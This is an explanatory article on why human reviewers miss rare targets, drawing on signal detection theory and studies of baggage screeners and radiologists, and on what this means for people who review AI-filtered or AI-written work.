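# Low-prevalence effects and vigilance decrement when AI pre-filters human review

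## What are the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement?

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. A target is the thing a reviewer is looking for, such as a weapon in a suitcase, a tumour in a scan or a wrong figure in an AI-written summary. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a target. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detections as a monitoring task goes on. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, often with airport screeners and radiologists in mind, whose targets are rare. The effects are now relevant to many more people because AI systems sort or write much of the material that people review, which changes how often reviewers encounter a target.

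Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in a simulated baggage screening task. Untrained volunteers looked at computer displays of overlapping objects, made to resemble X-ray images of luggage, and decided whether each display held a tool. With the task otherwise unchanged, they missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays held one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

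These experiments require many trials. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes 2,000 trials at the lowest prevalence and a few hundred at 50%. Even 2,000 displays include only 20 tools when 1% of them contain one. Wolfe also notes that false alarms, meaning reports of a target where there is none, became less common as the tools became rarer. The volunteers had become less willing to report a tool. Misses and false alarms matter equally in the laboratory, but in a hospital or an airport a miss usually does far more harm. Prevalence in such places is also lower than in most experiments. For example, screening finds three or four breast cancers in every 1,000 North American women examined. Researchers have since reported the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms, according to a review of earlier work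 in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

In a second experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, half of all trials contained a target, but there were several types of target, each with its own frequency. The volunteers missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. So people can miss a rare type of target more often even when targets in general are common. In mammography, for example, cancer appears in about 0.5% of cases, according to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, but architectural distortion, one marker of a possible cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The same thing could happen behind an AI filter, because even if half of the items in a pile deserve attention, the reviewer may see one kind of error only twice a year.

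### The vocabulary of detection

A reviewer who answers yes or no to each item can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test in which a person looks at 50 faces, 25 of them from an earlier list, and says whether each is old or new. If the old faces are treated as targets, the answers fall into four cells.

| | Observer reports a target | Observer reports none |
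|---|---|---|
| Target present (25 items) | 21 hits | 4 misses |
| Target absent (25 items) | 4 false alarms | 21 correct rejections |

Prevalence here is 25 out of 50, or 50%. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of targets present, which is 4 out of 25, or 16%. The detection rate is therefore 84%. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the 25 items without a target, which is also 16%.

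The person in the table is correct on 84% of the faces, but percent correct is a badly misleading summary of performance when targets are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time.

Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such tasks, replaces the single score with two. It assumes that every item gives the observer some amount of evidence, that targets give more of it on average than non-targets do, and that random variation makes the two groups overlap. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation, and it measures how well the observer can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a target. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, after a function z has converted each rate into standard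 deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

For the person in the table, d′ is 2.0 and c is 0, which means the person favours neither answer. Wixted compares this person with a second, who recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. The second person is correct only 74% of the time but has the same d′ of 2.0, with a criterion of −1 instead of 0. If the criterion were +1 and d′ stayed at 2.0, the formulas would give a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. The observer would miss half of the targets despite being just as able to tell targets from non-targets.

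Wolfe warns that psychologists typically use "sensitivity" to mean d′, while in medicine it means the detection rate. When the criterion in the example moves from 0 to +1, sensitivity in the medical sense falls from 84% to 50%, but sensitivity in the psychological sense does not change. A physician who reads in a psychology journal that low prevalence leaves sensitivity intact could easily and wrongly conclude that low prevalence does not reduce detections. The terms "discriminability" and "detection rate" are less ambiguous.

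Current evidence roughly supports the claim that low prevalence leaves d′ intact. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a low prevalence (between 1% and 30%) with one near 50%. At low prevalence, the criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large difference by the norms of psychology, but discriminability did not reliably change. A stricter criterion is therefore a large part of the effect, though a leading account also attributes it partly to a tendency to stop searching too soon.

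The direction of the shift looks secure, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can result from selective publication. Caruso and colleagues also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the original papers reported too little data. The shift was larger in experiments where observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Few workplaces can provide that feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for many working reviewers. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, and very few used rates below 1%, as found in cancer screening.

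The four outcomes apply when each item gets a single verdict, and Wolfe gives the Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, as an exception. One slide can hold many thousands of cells. A cytologist may mark one abnormal cell correctly, overlook another and mark a healthy one, so a single slide yields a hit, a miss and a false alarm. A long AI draft is similar. If one draft in five contains a single mistake and each draft has forty sentences, prevalence is 20% by draft and 0.5% by sentence. It is not obvious which of these rates determines how a person reads.

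### Rarity and time on task

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of occasional targets over the course of a long session, even though the task stays the same. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace it back to Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies of 1948.

The low-prevalence effect concerns how rare the targets are, while the vigilance decrement concerns how long the work has lasted. A baggage screener can miss a rare weapon in the first ten minutes of a shift, before any vigilance decrement has set in. The two are also usually studied with different experiments. In a vigilance task the target is typically fleeting, such as a slightly brighter flash or a brief pause in the movement of a clock hand, so an observer whose attention has wandered cannot look again. A mammogram, as Wolfe points out, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves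 on. AI-written text also stays on the screen until its reviewer moves on.

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) tested the effects of target rarity and time in the same experiment. Every two seconds, observers saw a row of six disks and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. Target rows made up 2% to 36% of the total, depending on the condition. As Klein and Feltmate recount, hits and false alarms both rose with the share of targets and tended to fall as the session went on. Discriminability (d′) did not change over time, but the criterion rose modestly, and it rose more where targets were rarer. This was one experiment with simple shapes, and researchers still dispute whether d′ falls in other vigilance tasks. But it suggests that the two effects can compound each other in someone who sees few targets over a long shift.

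### Residues and confirmation review

An AI system can decide some cases itself and leave the rest, called the residue, to a person. An email filter, for example, quarantines the messages it classes as malicious and delivers the others to an employee's inbox. Here the residue is the cleared pile, the messages the filter marked as clean, and any fraudulent message in it is one the filter missed. In other systems the residue is the flagged pile, as when an AI system dismisses the scans with the lowest risk scores and a radiologist reads the suspicious remainder. Whether filtering makes targets rarer or more common in the person's work depends largely on which pile that person receives.

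Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, simulated clerical work in which participants handled 300 emails, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They inferred a "prevalence paradox" in teams of people and machines, in which people become more likely to fall for the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. The evidence per person is thin, since 1% of 300 emails is only three attacks. The experimenters also set the attack rates directly, whereas a real filter would probably let through the more deceptive messages, so the remaining attacks would be harder to detect as well as rarer.

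In confirmation review, by contrast, the AI produces the work, which is usually correct, and a person approves or corrects it. A doctor reads an AI-written note of a consultation before signing it. A programmer glances at a command before allowing a coding agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, to run it. The reviewer's targets are the AI's mistakes, so prevalence is the AI's error rate, and the targets become rarer as the AI improves.

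A higher miss rate need not be bad news, because the number of escaped errors, those that get past both the AI and the reviewer, can still fall. The miss rates from the 2005 baggage experiment can illustrate this for a batch of 1,000 AI drafts. If 10% of the drafts contain an error, the reviewer misses 16% of 100 errors, and 16 escape. If a better AI reduces the share of drafts with an error to 1%, the reviewer misses 30% of ten errors, and three escape. Each error is nearly twice as likely to get past the reviewer, but the people who rely on the drafts receive far fewer errors.

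How reassuring the smaller number is depends on what the three errors are and whether anyone would find out about them. Both arrangements raise the question of whether the AI leaves behind errors that people rarely notice, because few of them reach a reviewer and because reviewers tend to miss errors they rarely encounter.

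## Why do people miss rare targets?

Rarity can lead an observer to decide, after examining a target, that the evidence is too weak, stop searching before reaching it, press the wrong key out of habit, or look straight at it without recognising it. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to misses, and the answer seems to depend partly on the kind of search.

### A stricter criterion

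An observer trying to minimize errors should become less willing to report a target as targets become rarer. Signal detection theory gives a formula for how much less willing, using a scale of evidence on which the average non-target falls at −d′/2 and the average target at +d′/2. Before the observer looks at an item, the odds that it is a target are p/(1−p), where p is prevalence. Evidence x multiplies those odds by e^(d′x), because targets produce that much evidence e^(d′x) times as often as non-targets do.

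Reporting a target makes sense when the resulting odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The best criterion c is the point at which the two are equal:

p/(1−p) × e^(d′c) × cost of a miss = cost of a false alarm

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the rule:

c = ln[(1−p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] / d′

If d′ is 2.5 and the two errors are equally bad, an ideal observer, meaning one who follows the rule exactly, would perform as follows.

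| Prevalence | Criterion (c) | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Errors in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 11% | 53 misses, 53 false alarms |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% | 36 misses, 15 false alarms |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% | 7 misses, 1 false alarm |

This observer tells targets from non-targets equally well in all three rows, yet misses almost three quarters of the targets in the last one. Saying no that often is correct under the rule. With d′ at 2.5, a target is about 23 times as likely as a non-target to look exactly like the average target. At 50% prevalence, an item that looks like this is a target 96% of the time. At 1% prevalence, it is a target only 19% of the time, because there are 99 non-targets for every target, so someone who simply wants to be right should say no.

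Keeping the neutral criterion of 0 at 1% prevalence would catch nine of the ten targets in 1,000 items, but it would also produce about 105 false alarms. The strict criterion makes about eight errors in all. (Approving everything without looking makes ten, so the ideal observer's effort saves only two.)

The best criterion changes when a miss is worse than a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because that weighting cancels the ratio of non-targets to targets. At 10% prevalence, a miss has to be nine times as bad. If a miss really is 99 times as bad, the strict criterion in the table does more than three times as much harm as the neutral one. The low-prevalence effect is therefore partly a reasonable response to the wrong weighting of errors. Reviewers who try to be right as often as possible will miss most of the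 rare targets that are hard to tell from non-targets, even where the people who depend on them would gladly accept many more false alarms.

Observers shift their criteria in the direction the rule predicts, though not always as far. Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, asked 15 novices to search simulated X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. The volunteers missed 15% of the weapons at 6% prevalence, 6% at 50% and 2% at 94%. Their d′ was 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence. The experimenters paid them by the hour, so a miss reduced their pay no more than a false alarm did. If both errors are weighted equally, the rule gives criteria of 0.76 at 6% prevalence and −0.76 at 94%, and the volunteers' criteria averaged 0.6 and −0.3.

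Telling people that misses matter more does not seem to remove the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked volunteers to treat a search for tools like an airport security task, in which they must miss nothing dangerous, and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. Volunteers who had no chance to revise their answers still missed 31% of the tools at 2% prevalence, compared with 10% at 50%. It is hard to know how much more weight the warning led volunteers to give misses, but the increase was clearly less than the factor of 49 that the rule requires at 2% prevalence.

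### Stopping the search too soon

The criterion applies to items the observer has examined. People also search for less time when targets are rare, so they may never examine the target. In the bag experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, volunteers took an average of 2.7 seconds to answer "absent" at 94% prevalence, 1.5 seconds at 50% and 1.2 seconds at 6%. The time they took to answer "present" changed much less, increasing as prevalence fell.

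Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed a model with two thresholds to account for both changes. The observer picks an item in the display and compares it with the first threshold, the criterion. If the evidence is strong enough, the observer answers "present" and the search ends. Otherwise, the observer either moves on to another item or, on reaching the quitting threshold, gives up and answers "absent". In the model, rare targets produce misses by raising the criterion, which leads the observer to reject a target after examining it, and by lowering the quitting threshold, which leads the observer to give up before examining the target.

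Wolfe and Van Wert tested a simpler explanation for missed targets, that people give any frequent answer quickly and carelessly, including "absent" when targets are rare. They put targets in 98% of simulated bags, so that "present" became the frequent answer. If frequency alone made answers hasty, the volunteers should have rushed their "present" answers. They did make more false alarms, but their "present" answers were no faster than usual. Their rare "absent" answers became much slower, as the model predicts for people who are reluctant to give up searching.

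In a second experiment, the same researchers gradually raised and lowered prevalence over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

Ending a search early can be as reasonable as using a strict criterion. Suppose that one more second of looking has a one in ten chance of revealing a target that is present. That second would reveal a target in about one display in 20 at 50% prevalence, but in only one in 1,000 at 1% prevalence. At the lower prevalence, an observer who always looked for the extra second would finish much later and find almost no additional targets.

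Besides rarity, how soon people usually find targets influences when they stop searching. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, experimenters tracked volunteers' eyes and controlled how soon they could find a target by adding it to the display at a chosen moment. When targets appeared after two seconds, volunteers gave up on target-free displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than when the experimenters did not intervene. They also looked at fewer items before giving up than volunteers whose targets appeared after four seconds. People apparently learn how long a successful search usually takes and stop soon after that. If this carries over to other work, a reviewer who usually finds obvious errors, such as a misspelt name at the top of a page, may stop before reaching one that takes longer to find.

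*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes earlier eye-tracking evidence that many misses of rare targets are selection errors, in which the observer answers "absent" without ever inspecting the target.

Both thresholds depend on an estimate of how common targets are, and observers seem to form it slowly. In the experiment with smoothly varying prevalence, behaviour lagged behind the actual rate, and Wolfe and Van Wert inferred that people average over about four dozen trials. Ishibashi and colleagues found little sign that the last 5, 10 or 20 bags affected how long people searched the next one. In another of their experiments, a fully reliable cue showed the probability of a target before each trial, but it changed search times only modestly, too little to explain the whole prevalence effect. The team concluded that explicit information can adjust an estimate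 built up from experience but cannot override it.

An average over 48 items estimates prevalence poorly when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, a run of 48 items contains no targets about 62% of the time, so a reviewer who relied only on such a run would often have no recent evidence that targets exist.

### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that observers often see the rare target, but only after they have pressed "absent". If so, the problem would be much easier to solve. They gave ten of their 20 volunteers a key for reversing the previous answer. Everyone searched pictures of three to 18 objects for a tool, in 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%.

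| Tools missed | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to correct | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Could correct, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Could correct, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The volunteers received no feedback, so they corrected only mistakes they had noticed themselves, and 94% of their corrections turned a miss into a hit. Response times also suggested that people noticed their misses. Volunteers who could not correct themselves answered about 0.23 seconds faster just before a miss than just before a hit, and they slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them about it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct their answers.

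The data don't fully support that conclusion. The rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with ten volunteers and 20 rare tools each, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. The searches were also easy, because a hammer among toys and birds is unmistakable once an observer looks at it, so most of the remaining errors were probably slips.

Other researchers responded by testing harder searches, and the effect persisted in both *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich and colleagues, 2008) and *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009). Van Wert and colleagues let observers correct their answers while searching simulated baggage images, but the observers still missed many rare weapons. Correction can help only if the observer has noticed the target, and in cluttered images people often have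 not.

Slowing people down has also had mixed results. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues issued "speeding tickets" to observers who answered too fast. The observers slowed down, but their miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people may have waited before starting to search, or used their attention to judge how much time had passed.

Outside the laboratory, hasty key presses probably cause more misses when the work is fast. Volunteers in the tool experiment averaged less than three seconds per display. Fleck and Mitroff note that airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, while radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A slip of the finger is therefore a more plausible explanation for a miss at an airport checkpoint than in a reading room. It is also plausible when a programmer approves a coding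 agent's commands every few seconds. The programmer may recognise a destructive command just after approving it, and an undo button would help if the command has not already run.

### Rare targets that people look at but do not recognise

People can also look directly at a rare target and fail to recognise it. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, using eye tracking and rapid sequences of images. The computer controls the pace of a rapid sequence, so observers cannot miss a target by giving up early. Observers still missed targets more often in these sequences when the targets were rare, and in the eye-tracking experiments they sometimes failed to report rare targets that their eyes had landed on. The researchers concluded that rarity can impair perception itself, in addition to affecting search time and key presses.

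This explanation is hard to distinguish from a strict criterion. An observer who looks at a target and does not report it may have failed to recognise it, or may have half-recognised it and wanted more evidence. Eye movements cannot show which happened, but they do show that extra searching time would not have prevented the miss.

More recent eye-tracking work suggests that rarity also affects where people look. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had volunteers search for a letter T among Ls. They reduced the effect by scattering extra trials with known targets through the task, which made targets seem more common. When there were two rare targets, T and O, volunteers improved mainly at finding the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that their attention went more readily to shapes resembling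 that letter. The number of items they inspected and their criterion did not change.

An account with only two thresholds has trouble explaining this improvement, which involved neither threshold. But Becker and colleagues examined what happens when rare targets come to seem more common, and the original rise in misses may also have other causes. Their result does fit the 2005 baggage research, which found that people miss rare types of target even when half of all displays contain a target of some type. If attention favours the features of familiar targets, a reviewer who mostly encounters wrong dates will look at dates and may miss an invented quotation.

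### How strong is the evidence for a criterion shift?

In their pooled analysis, Caruso and colleagues found a large criterion shift (g = −1.80) but no reliable change in d′ (g = 0.13). Here g is the difference in each measure between medium and low prevalence, divided by the spread among observers. The criterion result therefore does not mean that c changed by 1.80, and it cannot be used in the formula for the ideal observer.

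The 95% confidence interval for the criterion effect runs from −2.14 to −1.46. Because the experiments differed considerably, Caruso and colleagues also calculated the range in which a new study's true effect would probably fall, which is −3.50 to −0.10. Nearly any new experiment should therefore find a stricter criterion at low prevalence, but the shift could be very large or barely noticeable. For d′, the confidence interval includes zero, and a new study could plausibly find a change in either direction.

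The pooled experiments show no clear change in d′ at low prevalence, so early quitting is probably the smaller part of the effect in most of them. An observer who, after a complete search, detects 95% of targets and reports a target in 5% of target-free displays has a d′ of 3.3. If this observer began to stop halfway through, both rates would roughly halve, and d′ would fall to 1.9. If people commonly stopped this early, the pooled experiments should show a substantial drop in d′. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, do suggest that faster answers may explain the modest drops in d′ that they observed in some low-prevalence conditions.

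However, d′ cannot be calculated when an observer makes no false alarms, so Caruso and colleagues replaced a false alarm rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of target-free displays. An observer with no false alarms over 100 such displays is given a rate of 0.5%, and one with none over 1,000 is given 0.05%. That difference alone adds 0.7 to d′. Low-prevalence conditions usually contain more target-free displays, so this adjustment could hide some real loss of discriminability.

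Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between experiments explain the larger shifts in smaller studies better than selective publication does. They also argue that unpublished results would be unlikely to reverse the direction of the effect. The second point is more convincing. So many eligible comparisons were left out that nobody can say how much the missing data would reduce the average.

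Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew with the gap in prevalence between the two conditions, by about 0.05 for each percentage point. This relationship looked roughly linear, but the ideal observer's criterion does not change linearly at the very low rates that few experiments have covered. It rises as much when prevalence falls from 5% to 1% as from about 22% to 5%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with d′ at 2.5 and equal costs, the ideal observer would miss 93% of targets. Real observers may be much less strict, but a straight line through data at 2% to 5% is a poor basis for predicting their behavior at 0.1%.

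Feedback after every trial was the other factor that made a reliable difference, enlarging the shift by 0.97. The confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86), and the comparison is mostly between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too. Experiments that directly vary feedback give stronger evidence, and in some of them people without feedback became more willing to report rare targets.

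### Prevalence-induced concept change

Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed volunteers one coloured dot at a time and asked whether it was blue. The dots ranged from clearly purple to clearly blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. As blue dots became rarer, volunteers became more likely to call ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened when volunteers judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposals for scientific experiments were unethical. The researchers named this widening of a category prevalence-induced concept change.

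A reviewer whose criterion loosened as serious errors became rare would start to flag trivial oddities, so false alarms would rise and misses of borderline errors would fall. A stricter criterion would have the opposite effect.

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, found that feedback can determine which of the two effects occurs. They had 51 volunteers do the dot task twice, once with feedback after every dot and once without. After the first 200 dots, the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. Volunteers then called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, missing even some of the very bluest, and more dots blue when they didn't. In both cases, the main change was in the criterion, and d′ changed little.

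One explanation for the effect of feedback is that it changes what people can keep track of. A person without feedback knows only which answers they have given. When targets become rare, they notice that they are saying "no" more often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start to say "yes" to doubtful items. A person with feedback also knows which answers were wrong. At low prevalence most items are non-targets, so a growing share of the reported mistakes are false alarms, and the person responds by becoming stricter.

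A second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that volunteers who had first completed the task with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They appeared to carry over the strict criterion they had just learned. The order of training and work may therefore matter, at least for a while.

The dot task involves no searching, since there is only one item to judge. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested people with and without feedback as they searched for a T among Ls, at prevalences of 80% and 20%. The 106 volunteers with feedback missed more targets at 20% and gave up sooner on target-free displays. The 98 volunteers without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they made more false alarms at the lower prevalence. A prevalence of 20% is high for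 screening, so it is uncertain whether this pattern would hold at 1%.

More realistic tasks have generally shown a weaker version of this effect. Caruso and colleagues recount that when people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells without feedback, they no longer became stricter about what counted as a target, but they did not reliably widen their definition either. When people matched photographs of unfamiliar faces, they missed more of the rare mismatches only if they received feedback.

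People who receive no feedback can still show the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers in Fleck and Mitroff's tool experiment received none, and those who could not correct their answers missed three times as large a share of tools at 2% prevalence as at 50%. One possible reason is that a message on the screen told them before each set of trials whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, so they did not need feedback to learn that tools were rare. Another possible reason is that tools are unambiguous. A person can widen the category of blue to include a purplish dot, but has little room to widen the category of tools when the other objects are birds and fruit.

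### Reviewers who seldom learn of their misses

Most working reviewers get some feedback, but much less than volunteers in a laboratory, and it is likely to be one-sided. If a reviewer flags a correct figure in an AI-written report, someone will check it and say that it was fine. If the reviewer approves a wrong figure, the mistake may be found months later, reported to somebody else or never found. Reviewers therefore learn about their false alarms far more reliably than about their misses. Lyu and colleagues explain that people become stricter because they learn of their false alarms, so this kind of feedback could produce a strict criterion even in someone who almost never learns the right answer. That is an inference from their account, and they list the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback among the questions still to be studied.

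Reviewers may also learn that errors are rare without any feedback on their own answers. An employer who announces that an AI system is 99% accurate tells reviewers roughly how rare errors are, much as the on-screen messages did in the tool experiment. The experiments with cues suggest that such an announcement would have only a limited effect at first, and that reviewers' own experience of finding almost no errors would gradually matter more.

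Laboratory results suggest that reviewers who have no idea how common errors are may keep the same criterion, or even loosen it, as errors become rarer. This would help most with doubtful items that they examine, such as a sentence that could be read as either accurate or misleading, but not with a paragraph they never reached. Occasional summary feedback, which many workplaces could provide, might have a different effect from feedback after every item, but the evidence is very thin. All six comparisons with summary feedback that Caruso and colleagues could include came from a single publication.

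## Do trained professionals miss rare targets too?

Most research on rare targets uses volunteers, who have little practice and whose misses harm nobody. The evidence suggests that professionals mostly don't resist the low-prevalence effect either, despite having far more training and far more at stake. There is much less evidence about professionals, who are hard to test at realistic rates. As Wolfe points out, a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year, but could not read that many in an afternoon. If 0.3% of mammograms show cancer, a test with 50 cancers would require nearly 17,000 mammograms.

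### Airport screeners

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) replaced the pictures of tools from their 2005 experiment with more realistic X-ray images of bags. Volunteers missed 20% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2%. The realistic images were harder to search even when targets were common, and the miss rate still more than doubled when targets were rare.

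Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues then tested real screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). Their 125 participants had just finished training for US airport checkpoints and took the test as part of their final evaluation, so they had good reason to try hard. They searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat and the screeners learned whether each answer was right. The fifth returned to low prevalence.

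The new screeners missed a larger share of threats at low prevalence than at high prevalence. They did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and their criterion was looser, so some benefit of the fourth block carried over. The cause of that benefit is unclear, because the fourth block had both more threats and full feedback, and by the fifth block the screeners had also had more practice. The main comparison has a similar problem, because only the high-prevalence block had full feedback. The results match those from volunteers and suggest that training does not prevent the effect. But these screeners had barely started the job, so we don't know whether years of experience at a checkpoint would prevent it.

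At one European airport, experienced screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats projected onto X-ray images of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. No matching figure exists for the same screeners when threats are common, so we can't tell how much rarity lowers their detection rate. Some projected images also contain visible artifacts, which may make them easier to spot than a real weapon.

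### The rarest items in a baggage game

Few experiments include enough trials to study targets that appear less than once in 500 items. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, psychologists at Duke University, instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-ray images of luggage for prohibited items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* compares how often each item appeared with how often players found it. Of the game's 78 prohibited items, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

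Detection in the game closely followed the logarithm of target frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). On a logarithmic curve, a fall in frequency from 1% to 0.1% lowers detection by as many percentage points as a fall from 10% to 1%. A straight line fitted to ordinary laboratory experiments would predict a much smaller loss between 1% and 0.1%, because the two rates are less than one percentage point apart. This is some reason to think that laboratory results at 2% to 5% understate how often people miss targets at the rates found in screening.

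Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) puts the amount of data at 20 million bags, while the Association for Psychological Science puts it at about 200 million trials. Even with the smaller number, an item in 0.1% of bags would have appeared 20,000 times, so chance is not a serious explanation for the poor detection.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. The players were anonymous people using their phones, and missing a stick of dynamite had no real consequences. The rare and common items were also different objects, so if the rare ones happened to be smaller or easier to confuse with harmless ones, players would have missed more of them at any frequency. Players also had fewer chances to learn what a rare item looks like, so their misses may reflect unfamiliarity as well as low expectations.

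The last distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Telling screeners to expect a weapon might help if they miss it because they don't expect one, but if they don't know what it looks like, they need to see examples. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about airport security, because rare weapons are unfamiliar both in the game and at a checkpoint.

Practice with other weapons is a poor substitute for those examples. Arthur Kramer and colleagues at the University of Illinois had people search X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. The participants became better at spotting the knives they practised on, but little of the improvement transferred to new ones. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at recognising the practised knives but not at scanning the bags.

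### Cancers added to routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested experienced radiologists at a realistic prevalence. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with fictitious patient details into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but because they were added slowly, the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists, who had five to 30 years of experience, had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case as out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours.

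| | Routine screening (about 1% prevalence) | Laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′), calculated from the rates above | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from the rates above | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during routine screening. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible to at least some specialists in every missed case.

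The 30% is not an estimate of the miss rate in an ordinary clinic, because some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had once read as normal, and in which the cancer became apparent only in hindsight. Including these cases made the test harder, but equally so in both settings. Wolfe notes that 30% is still within the 20% to 30% range that researchers estimate for cancers missed in screening, and suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of those misses.

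That estimate assumes that prevalence explains most of the gap between 12% and 30%, but the two settings differed in several other ways. The readers were not all the same people. Each added case went to whichever radiologist happened to receive it. Each of the 14 radiologists saw only about eight of these cases, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. Each of the 50 cancers was read only once in the clinic, and the 95% confidence interval for the clinical miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The six laboratory readers had made 41% of the clinical readings, and the pattern was the same in those readings alone, though less certain because the sample was smaller.

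The difference in setting is a more serious problem. Evans and colleagues argue that any cause other than low prevalence would have to make radiologists miss more cancers when they believed they were doing their real job, and that motivation should make them miss fewer. But the consequences of a false alarm also differ. A false alarm in the clinic means a healthy woman has to return for more tests, while one in the laboratory affects no one. Radiologists might therefore flag more mammograms in a laboratory at any prevalence.

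The false alarms fit a change in criterion less well than the misses do. If only the criterion had changed, with d′ staying at 1.8, radiologists who missed 30% of cancers would have flagged about 10% of the normal mammograms, but they flagged 20%. They may have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, perhaps because they were interrupted or stopped searching sooner. The gap could also be partly chance, since there were only 50 normal cases.

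A cleaner experiment would be very difficult to run because radiologists would immediately notice if researchers added enough cancers to a screening service to raise prevalence even to 10%. Evans and colleagues suggest adding cases to the follow-up clinics that examine women with suspicious mammograms, where cancer is much more common. That would compare two real clinics instead of a clinic and a laboratory, but doctors in follow-up clinics know that someone has already flagged each case.

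Despite these weaknesses, this is probably the best evidence that experienced professionals miss more targets when targets are rare. The specialists' colleagues, and often the specialists themselves, had the same images and the time to study them. Wolfe also reports similar effects among cytologists reading tests for cervical cancer. Differences in setting may well explain some of the gap in mammography, but they are unlikely to explain all of these results.

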